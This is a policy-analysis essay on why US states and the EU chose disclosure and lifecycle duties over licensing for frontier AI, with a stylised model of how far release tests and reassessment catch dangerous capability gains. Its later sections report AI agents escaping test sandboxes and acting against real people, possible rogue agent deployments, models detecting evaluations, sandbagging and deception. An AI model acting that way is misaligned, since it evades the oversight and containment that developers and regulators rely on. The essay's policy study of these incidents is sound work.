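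The most serious difficulty is the quality of the tests. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by Gizmodo, objected that the Great American AI Act relied on federal testing frameworks that do not yet exist. Even a fairly good test would pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. For example, a test might catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. If officials used it on 55 models, five of them dangerous, they would stop four dangerous models and five safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. The testing would be inadequate if that model could cause mass casualties, but it would still have prevented four dangerous releases while needlessly delaying five safe ones.

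Wide discretion also creates a risk that officials will use pre-release review against companies they dislike. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the June order was aimed at the company. A published standard and a right to go to court, as in the Senate plan, would make such targeting harder.

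Fable 5 had been through government testing. Anthropic says US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards in the weeks before launch. A licence granted on June 8 would have been based on the same tests. Amazon researchers still found a way around the safeguards, and within three days of the release the government wanted the model withdrawn.

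## Why lawmakers chose disclosure over licensing

When Congress began debating powers to block releases in 2026, California, New York and the EU had already settled on laws without a licence. The popular explanation is that models kept gaining abilities after their first training run, so lawmakers lost faith in a single test before release. If that is what happened, three things should be visible:

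1. Lawmakers cite gains from post-training, tools or computation at the time of use as a reason for their choice.
2. The change follows September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model.
3. The people who removed release gates give such gains as their reason.

Lawmakers did not create a licence, and in California and New York they also gave up bans on unreasonably risky releases. An explanation has to cover both decisions, because the cause of one may not account for the other.

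### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including continuing duties for the most capable models |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act with a deployment ban |
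| June 17, 2025 | California's expert group publishes its report |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| March 27, 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the amendment that removes New York's ban |

The EU adopted its continuing duties too early for reasoning models to have caused them. SB 1047 also predates o1-preview. It combined yearly re-evaluation with a release ban, so its sponsors did not treat the two as alternatives. Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days after o1-preview came out, which left little time for evidence about reasoning models to affect a debate that had begun in February.

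New York fits the explanation worst. Its legislature passed a deployment ban nine months after the release of o1-preview, in a bill that also required developers to test what a model could do with more computation. Five days later, California's experts published a report that discussed the same models and recommended disclosure. The legislators and the experts both knew that models could improve after training, but they disagreed about what the law should require.

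Lawmakers in 2025 could easily have found the argument about gains made after the first training run. In February of that year, Caputo (2025) wrote in a draft paper that progress through ever larger first training runs seemed to be ending, with serious consequences for rules built on it. It is unclear whether any lawmakers who dropped an approval requirement relied on this argument.

### Newsom's veto

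In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

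Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but he did not mention reasoning models, post-training or tools. He also did not mention the release ban, so his message does not explain why it was removed.

Governor Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 are also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models, exempts companies with less revenue from its main duties, and applies whether or not people use a model in a high-risk setting. If scope had been his deciding reason for vetoing SB 1047, he would have had similar grounds to veto SB 53.

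SB 53 requires much less of developers. For a violation that caused harm, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have been over $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe at the time that Governor Newsom really found SB 1047 insufficiently comprehensive, and noted that Newsom had faced heavy lobbying. This is a guess about motive, but a comparison of the two bills supports it.

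### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI. The study contains the best evidence that later capability gains influenced lawmakers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) said that foundation models had improved rapidly in the months since the veto. It attributed much of the improvement to models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, using more computation while they work on a problem. It also described progress in agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which could book reservations and order groceries with little supervision.

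Bommasani and colleagues cited dangers that developers had said could arrive soon. Google had reported that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro "in the next few months" might reach the company's critical level for assisting cyberattacks. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues added that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the harm they could do in use.

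The report bases its case for new policy on the evidence dilemma. It quotes a warning from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that waiting could leave society unprepared, "for instance if sudden leaps in AI capabilities, and their associated risks, occur". This argument alone does not favour disclosure, because the possibility of sudden leaps could equally justify strict licensing.

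Bommasani and colleagues respond to the dilemma by recommending laws that produce evidence. They call their approach "trust but verify", and it has several parts:

1. Developers, who know most about their models, publish how they test them and reduce the risks.
2. Independent evaluators check these claims, with legal protection for research done in the public interest.
3. Employees can report dangerous conduct without retaliation.
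4. Developers must report harmful events to the government, and users may do so.
5. Officials use what they learn to enforce existing laws and decide whether they need new ones.

The argument for requiring disclosure rests mostly on what companies already know but do not disclose. On a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31% for openness about reducing risks and 15% for openness about a model's effects after release. The report's main historical examples are tobacco companies, which publicly cast doubt on the harm from smoking while their own research confirmed it, and oil companies, which did much the same with climate forecasts. Cigarettes did not become more dangerous after they went on sale, so the case for making tobacco companies disclose their research did not depend on new dangers appearing later.

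The report argues for incident reporting partly because it can reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the reporting criteria to allow for such unforeseen risks. They also warned against relying on training compute alone to decide which models to regulate, partly because developers were shifting computation from training to use.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill and did not compare disclosure with licensing. One of their examples of successful regulation includes a licence. Pesticide makers must submit safety studies and register their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency before selling them, and regulators later re-evaluate the products as knowledge improves. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a similar combination of prior approval and lifecycle duties for the riskiest AI models.

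### What California's legislature added and removed

State Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as putting the report's recommendations into law. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens with the evidence dilemma, including the line about sudden leaps. A finding in the draft bill called for legislation to "track the frontier" of AI research and alert the public to its risks. The enacted findings also justify incident reporting partly on the grounds that advanced capabilities may emerge.

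Legislators cited rapid changes in AI capabilities as a reason to watch developers more closely. The committee described SB 1047's release ban and noted that SB 53 was narrower, but it did not argue that later capability improvements had made such a ban obsolete.

The committee's July amendments would have required a developer to report to the attorney general the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds for a dangerous capability. If a company expected a model to stay below its biological threshold, but a new round of post-training took the model past it, the company would have had 15 days to tell the state, even if nobody had been hurt. The clause was deleted before the law was enacted, and under the enacted law reaching a threshold is not an incident. The deletion suggests that lawmakers did not see unexpected capabilities as the main problem, since that view would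 have given them a strong reason to keep the clause.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the expert report with showing how to balance innovation and safety, and stressed the lack of a national AI framework. He did not mention later gains. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the report's three leaders welcomed the law as a step towards their "trust but verify" principles.

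Ziosi and colleagues gave speed a larger role in a later account, published in November 2026. They wrote that the evidence dilemma comes from how quickly AI changes, and that SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. They include Cuéllar and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report, so they know the reasoning well. But they were explaining the law a year after it passed, and partly defending their own advice.

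### Hochul's reasons in New York

Governor Hochul said she changed the RAISE Act because it lacked specificity. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she said that she and the legislature had agreed to require incident reports within 72 hours and published frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency".

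Her complaint is about legal clarity. A company can more easily tell whether it has published a framework than predict whether a court will find a risk "unreasonable". That is a serious objection to a release ban with a vague standard, but it would apply equally to a model that never improved after training.

The immediate source of New York's new text was California's SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing an almost word-for-word copy of that law, and that California had changed it significantly at the request of AI developers. The amendment removed the tests with more computation and added software, which New York would probably have kept if later gains had persuaded it to change course.

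### What EU lawmakers wrote

EU lawmakers made the clearest official statements about later capability gains, and they wrote them before reasoning models appeared. Recital 110, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, says that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model" and depend on factors such as its "access to tools". Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market and continuous risk assessment afterwards. Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute.

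EU lawmakers therefore had a version of the revised argument in mind when they wrote the continuing duties. The Act never proposed a licence for general-purpose models, so they did not use the argument to reject one. The main dispute in late 2023 was whether to have binding rules for these models at all. France, Germany and Italy favoured "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", largely because they feared strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

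Reasoning models could still influence the code of practice, whose first draft came out in November 2024, two months after o1-preview. The final code lists extra computation at the time of use as a possible reason to update a Model Report. But the drafters were working out the details of duties that the Act had already set, and they had no authority to add a licence.

### Lobbying by the industry

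Industry pressure explains more of the American record. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill and chose Li to help lead the expert group. Fortune (2024) described her as a vocal opponent of the bill whose AI start-up had raised $230 million. But she was one of three leaders, and the reviewers of the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, and Markus Anderljung, who had argued for licensing in 2023.

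For SB 53, it is possible to compare what companies asked for with what they got. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Their requests, which the committee's July analysis reproduces, included these six:

| Request | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Limit the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers | A state department can only recommend changes |
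| Stop defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and protect them under a separate term if necessary | The rules cover certain employees and leave contractors out |
| Accept high-level summaries in place of detailed transparency reports | Large developers summarise their assessments |
| Add a test of intent to the ban on misleading statements | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
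| Make the incident deadline more flexible | The deadline is still 15 days |
| Focus on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Compute and revenue thresholds determine who is covered |

The groups got all or much of what they wanted on the first four, and on contractors the law went further than they had asked. Legislators may have had other reasons for some of these changes.

The overlap suggests, but does not prove, that lobbying weakened SB 53's disclosure duties. It is weaker evidence that lobbying removed the release ban, because Wiener had left the ban out of SB 53 from the start, after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Any industry influence on that choice most likely came through the veto, which showed him what the governor would not sign.

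In New York, companies lobbied while the deployment ban was still in the bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the signing as a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology firms. Berman and Oberfield report that companies pressed their views aggressively and persuaded Hochul to soften the bill, but failed to extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to 15 days. These accounts contain no report of a company asking specifically for the ban to be removed, although any developer subject to it had an obvious interest in its removal.

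### The threat from Washington

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years through a provision in President Trump's budget bill. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* describes the provision as hotly contested. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. A week later, Wiener expanded SB 53, which had covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to include published safety protocols and incident reports. The threat of federal preemption may well have kept the bill narrow until then, but when it receded, he added disclosure duties rather than a release ban.

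Federal pressure also can't explain Newsom's 2024 veto, when Congress was not close to overriding state AI laws. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

The threat of federal action may have mattered more in New York. Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The threat did not stop her from regulating, and Berman and Oberfield saw her signature as an act of defiance. But it made matching California more attractive, since the same rules in two large states are easier to defend than conflicting ones. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for reducing "patchwork policy". The threat can explain why Hochul chose California's text, but not why that text contained no ban.

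### Staff, free speech and interstate trade

Licensing requires officials who can test advanced models, and neither state had many. Several commenters on the draft California Report doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI. Bommasani and colleagues noted that incident reporting can cost a government less than other rules, because officials wait for companies to report instead of monitoring them continuously. Even so, the federal cybersecurity agency expected its own reporting system for cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

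Limited staff plausibly explains why lawmakers did not propose a state licence. It explains less well why the release bans did not survive, because under both bills developers would have judged their own models and the attorney general would have gone to court only in disputed cases. Those lawsuits would have required technical experts, but far fewer than approving every model.

Free-speech law is a weaker explanation. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them, so a disclosure law also raises a constitutional question. Bommasani and colleagues advised that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A licence could face a different challenge if a court treated publishing a model's code or weights as speech, but their report discusses only the risk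 to disclosure. That risk may have affected how California wrote its disclosure duties, but it is not a reason to prefer them to a licence.

The Constitution also limits state laws that burden trade between states. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so a ban in California or New York could affect users in Texas. Trump's December order named interstate commerce as a ground for suing states. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though it mostly affected farmers elsewhere, so effects outside the state do not alone make a state law invalid. Newsom did not raise this concern in his veto message, nor did Hochul in the quoted part of her approval message.

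### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such statutes would still apply when capabilities improve without a large new training run. If a developer doubles a model's usefulness with better tools, the model's training compute may stay the same, but the company is still large enough to be covered.

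SB 53 partly works this way. Its heavier duties fall on companies above a revenue threshold, and the framework describes how a company manages risk across its models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper on July 7, 2025, one day before the amendments that turned SB 53 into a general transparency law, so it is very unlikely to have inspired them. The Assembly committee credited Anthropic with the idea of a revenue threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

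Lawmakers who decide to regulate companies must still choose between disclosure and licensing, since the licence that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 would also have applied to companies.

### Other governments facing the same models

China has seen the same progress in AI and still requires official approval before some services launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials must accept it before the launch, so it works like a licence. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

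Chinese regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and they kept the approval system after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Companies need approval before they release a service, and afterwards they must update their filing within ten working days when the information in it changes.

The Chinese system is an imperfect comparison, because it mainly controls what a service tells the public, especially about politics. A company that uses a powerful model only internally does not need to file it with regulators. China's example shows that approval requirements can work for some purposes even with reasoning models, but those models may still make it hard to test for dangerous capabilities.

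South Korea made a choice closer to California's. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on December 26, 2024, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle of AI systems above a compute threshold, later set at 10^26 operations. Companies must also monitor safety incidents and report the results of all this work to the science ministry, but they do not need a licence for these systems. The Act took effect in January 2026.

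Some of the 19 bills that South Korea's National Assembly merged into the Act were older than o1-preview, although the Assembly acted three months after that model's release, which fits the popular explanation. The bills' sponsors also wanted to promote the country's AI industry. South Korea has no state governments whose laws a national parliament might override, so its choice shows that a country can adopt lifecycle duties without the pressure that Washington put on California and New York.

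The strongest evidence that surprise can push policy toward tighter control comes from the US, where new capabilities made officials more willing to restrict releases. As models became better at hacking in 2026, senators discussed a power to block releases, and the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

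### How well the explanation fits each jurisdiction

In California, the evidence partly supports the explanation that later capability gains led lawmakers to choose disclosure. These gains helped to justify disclosure and incident reporting, and the expert report discussed reasoning models at length. But no official cited the gains as a reason for abandoning the release ban, and legislators deleted the clause that dealt with them most directly. The veto, which followed heavy lobbying, better explains why there is no ban, and a shortage of expert staff probably helps to explain why the state never proposed a licence.

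New York offers almost no evidence that reasoning models led lawmakers to drop the deployment ban. Those models were already in use when the legislature adopted the ban, and the governor who removed it objected to vague wording. Industry pressure and the wish to match California explain the removal much better, though the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

The EU had not planned to license general-purpose models, so neither reasoning models nor concern about changes over a model's life caused it to move away from licensing. That concern clearly helped to shape the continuing duties, and reasoning models probably influenced the details of the code.

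China's record is only weak evidence against the explanation, because its approval requirement serves a different purpose. South Korea's record is consistent with the explanation, but the only support it offers is the date of its Act.

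## Whether the duties suit sudden capability gains

Lifecycle duties could suit sudden capability gains even if lawmakers chose them mainly for other reasons. How well the duties work depends on when a dangerous ability appears, who can notice it, and whether anyone can still prevent harm by then.

### When a surprise appears

Testers may miss a model's dangerous ability before release. They may have too little time or computation, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it, and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

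Other surprises appear when a company's own staff use a model before the public can. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, according to the report.

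A developer can also add an ability after release, through more post-training, new tools or more computation per question. Such gains are the easiest to catch, because the developer knows the change is coming and can test the updated system before customers get it.

Finally, outsiders can unlock an ability that the developer never found, for example by building a better scaffold or bypassing the safeguards. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, the developer may never find out.

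| When the ability appears | Duty most likely to reveal it | What could prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present at release but missed in testing | Reassessment and access for outside evaluators (EU code) | Restricting or withdrawing the model |
| Found in internal use | Summaries of internal-use risk (California, New York); tests during development (EU code) | Stopping the internal use |
| Added by the developer after release | Assessment before the update (EU code); new transparency report if the model is "substantially modified" (state laws) | Holding back or reversing the update |
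| Unlocked by outsiders on the developer's computers | Monitoring after release (EU code) | Blocking users, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model |
| Unlocked by outsiders in an open-weight model | Monitoring of public sources (EU code); reports from the public (state laws) | Only an earlier decision not to publish the weights |

In most of these cases, preventing harm depends on the developer, but the state laws do not ensure that it can act quickly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's shutdown duty.

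The state laws also require the same transparency report for publishing a model's weights as for opening a paid service, though the developer can shut off only the service. A developer could reduce the danger by offering the model on its own computers for a few months before publishing the weights, which would give outsiders time to find unexpected capabilities while the developer could still withdraw the model. The EU code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, but the state laws let the developer decide whether to use it.

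### A model with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much each kind of check could contribute. Suppose 40% of dangerous capability gains arise after release, and testing before release finds 70% of the rest. Testing only before release would then catch 60% × 70% = 42% of all dangerous gains. If later reassessment finds half of the gains that arise after release, it adds 40% × 50% = 20 percentage points, for a total of 62%.

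More generally, the total share found is (1 − *a*)*d* + *ar*, where *a* is the share of gains that arise after release, *d* is the share of existing dangers that the release test finds, and *r* is the share of later gains that reassessment finds. The table shows how the total changes with these figures.

| Invented case | Gains after release | Found by release test | Found by reassessment | Gate catches | Reassessment adds | Total |
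|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 70% | 50% | 42% | 20 points | 62% |
| Few later gains | 10% | 70% | 50% | 63% | 5 points | 68% |
| Mostly later gains | 80% | 70% | 50% | 14% | 40 points | 54% |
| Better release test | 40% | 90% | 50% | 54% | 20 points | 74% |
| Tests often misled | 40% | 30% | 20% | 18% | 8 points | 26% |

If few capability gains arise after release, a regulator with a limited budget should spend most of it on the release test. But even a perfect release test would catch only 20% of gains if the other 80% arose later. At the starting accuracies of 70% for the release test and 50% for reassessment, reassessment catches more gains than the release test once about 58% of them arise after release.

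Reassessment can also find dangers that the first test missed. These make up 18% of the total in the starting case. If later checks found half of them, the overall figure would rise from 62% to 71%. Neither a licence nor a self-applied gate provides this second check unless the law also requires testing after release.

For an open-weight model, reassessment may still find the 20 points of later gains, but the developer can't withdraw the copies, so the share that anyone can still stop is 42%. It may well be lower, because people who hold the weights can modify the model more freely than customers of a hosted service can. If 60% of gains arose after release, the gate would stop only 28%. A safety margin at release could raise this figure.

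The calculation so far assumes that anyone who finds a danger also stops it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer might instead add weak safeguards and go ahead. Suppose a disclosure law leads to the same tests and reassessments, but developers act effectively on only 80% of the dangers they find. They would then stop 80% × 62% = 49.6% of dangerous gains, more than the 42% stopped by a strictly enforced one-time gate. If they act effectively on less than about 68%, the gate does better. A law that combined the gate with enforceable reassessment would stop the full 62%.

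The comparison depends heavily on how often developers act on such findings, and no good estimate of that exists. The calculation also counts every gain equally. Suppose 99 of 100 dangerous gains would each cause $10 million in damage and one would cause $10 billion. That one gain would do about ten times as much damage as the other 99 together, so a system that caught 62 of the 100 could still miss most of the harm.

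### Time to respond and time to harm

A discovery after release prevents harm only if the danger is detected, reported and dealt with before somebody gets hurt. If harm comes first in half the cases where reassessment finds a later gain, reassessment prevents harm from 10 points of gains instead of 20. Developers would then have to act on about 81% of their findings for disclosure to match the one-time gate.

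A developer can detect misbehaviour quickly and still take hours to stop it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which an agent found a way to reach a chatbot outside its test environment. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so faster detection would have made little difference.

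The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, half the time that the EU code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A report submitted on the last permitted day would have reached officials after the attack was over.

Sometimes detection takes far longer than any reporting deadline. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been connected to the internet. The company found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they included the fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

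If the January break-in had been reportable, officials would have learned of it 12 days sooner under New York's deadline than under California's. But both deadlines would have started running only in August, about seven months after the event. A requirement to monitor tests properly could have saved far more time than a shorter deadline.

Incident reports are better at preventing repeats. Suppose five developers use test environments with the same flaw, and a model escapes from one of them on day 0. The developer notices on day 2 and reports the escape on day 17. Officials warn the other four on day 24, and all of them fix the flaw by day 40. If the next escapes would otherwise have happened on days 60, 120, 180 and 240, the report prevents four of the five escapes. If the second escape had happened on day 20, the report would have come too late to prevent it.

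Anthropic's cases fit this pattern. All four break-ins happened during misconfigured tests built by the same outside partner. At least one of the others probably came after the January break-in, because it involved Claude Mythos 5, a much newer model. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in when it happened and told the partner, it might have prevented the later one.

AISI also changed its practices after an incident. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its testing by October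 1, about two months after the first announcement. AISI published the changes partly to help others who do similar work.

Anthropic described its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after announcing its first three incidents. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but disclosing these warning signs did not prevent the first break-ins.

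Neither AISI nor Anthropic needed an incident law to make these announcements. A confidential report to a state office would have helped other developers less, unless officials passed on a warning. Some harms, such as the release of a contagious biological weapon, could be so large that preventing a repeat would not be enough.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July, including unreleased ones. One part assesses misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer would reject, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of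 Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That leaves little protection against a sudden capability gain, because the main reason for thinking the models safe would disappear as they became more capable. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The review came 97 days after the date the risk assessment applied to.

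METR's review shows that disclosure can expose a weak safety argument before a disaster, but it was fairly light because METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with much more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned this 113 days after the date in question. The delay would have mattered much more if the threshold had marked an immediate danger.

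*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but the suspicion makes a good result less reassuring.

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU code requires signatories to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. The state laws have no comparable requirement.

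In the invented calculation, misleading tests reduce both what the gate catches and what reassessment adds. A government examiner would face the same problem as the developer, so AISI's finding doesn't favour either self-assessment or licensing. It does make monitoring of real use more valuable, because a model that treated every task as a test would also behave well in practice. But monitoring is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help developers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a similar difficulty with measuring the abilities that matter for AI research.

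The clearest example of a developer holding back a model is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on September 28. It had planned to launch the model in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

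OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra even though no official had to approve it, so a developer's own release checks can work. But one public case does not show how often developers find similar problems and release the model anyway. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time, because a state investigation was open and the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier. A smaller company with the same results and less public attention might have decided differently.

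The case also provides little evidence about hidden abilities, because the tests found the problem before release. Withholding a model from public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using it internally, where several of the year's incidents began.

### The case for disclosure first

Regulators need a good test to decide whether a model can be released, and disclosure can supply the evidence for designing one. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last step, and they expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. On this view, a disclosure law is both an alternative to stricter rules and preparation for them.

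Recurring duties also cover dangers that a check at release would miss. METR considers regular risk assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at public release. Anthropic's August report, for example, disclosed a problem that testing a finished product would not have revealed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

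According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest bills became law. If the realistic alternative in the three states whose laws AEI compared in October was no frontier law, supporters of disclosure can fairly compare it with that alternative rather than with an ideal licensing system that lacked the votes.

This case depends on the disclosed evidence being good enough to learn from, but the public often sees only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions meant that readers had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

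A redacted report can also give a different impression from the full text. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

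Supporters could reply that the problem is badly designed disclosure, and that the outside review did reveal the difference. They would then have to accept stronger duties than SB 53 imposes, since it lets developers redact without permission and does not require them to give outside reviewers access.

### The case that disclosure comes too late

Disclosure can fail to prevent harm even when every document is accurate. A developer may report a dangerous ability only on the day it releases the model, or find one later and report it within the deadline but after somebody has already used it. The faster abilities improve, the less time there is between the first warning and serious harm.

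Outside reviewers don't solve this problem if they have no power to act. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators, such as METR's, access similar to that of its employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

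METR's November review weakens the first objection, because in it METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below an early-warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, since METR could have concluded that the models were dangerous but could not have ordered Anthropic to stop using them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a middle course. Developers would publish frameworks that meet federal standards and undergo government examinations and government-assigned audits. They would also report confidentially, every quarter and whenever there was a material change, on how far they had automated their own research. Officials would then not have to wait for an accident or rely entirely on an auditor the developer chose.

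Defenders of the present laws can reply that a release gate would also have come too late to prevent most of the known incidents of 2026. LawAI (2026) recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all announced, within a few weeks that summer, serious failures to contain AI agents. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four break-ins and AISI's incident all happened during tests. A law that required more testing before release, without rules for containing the models, could have made such accidents more likely.

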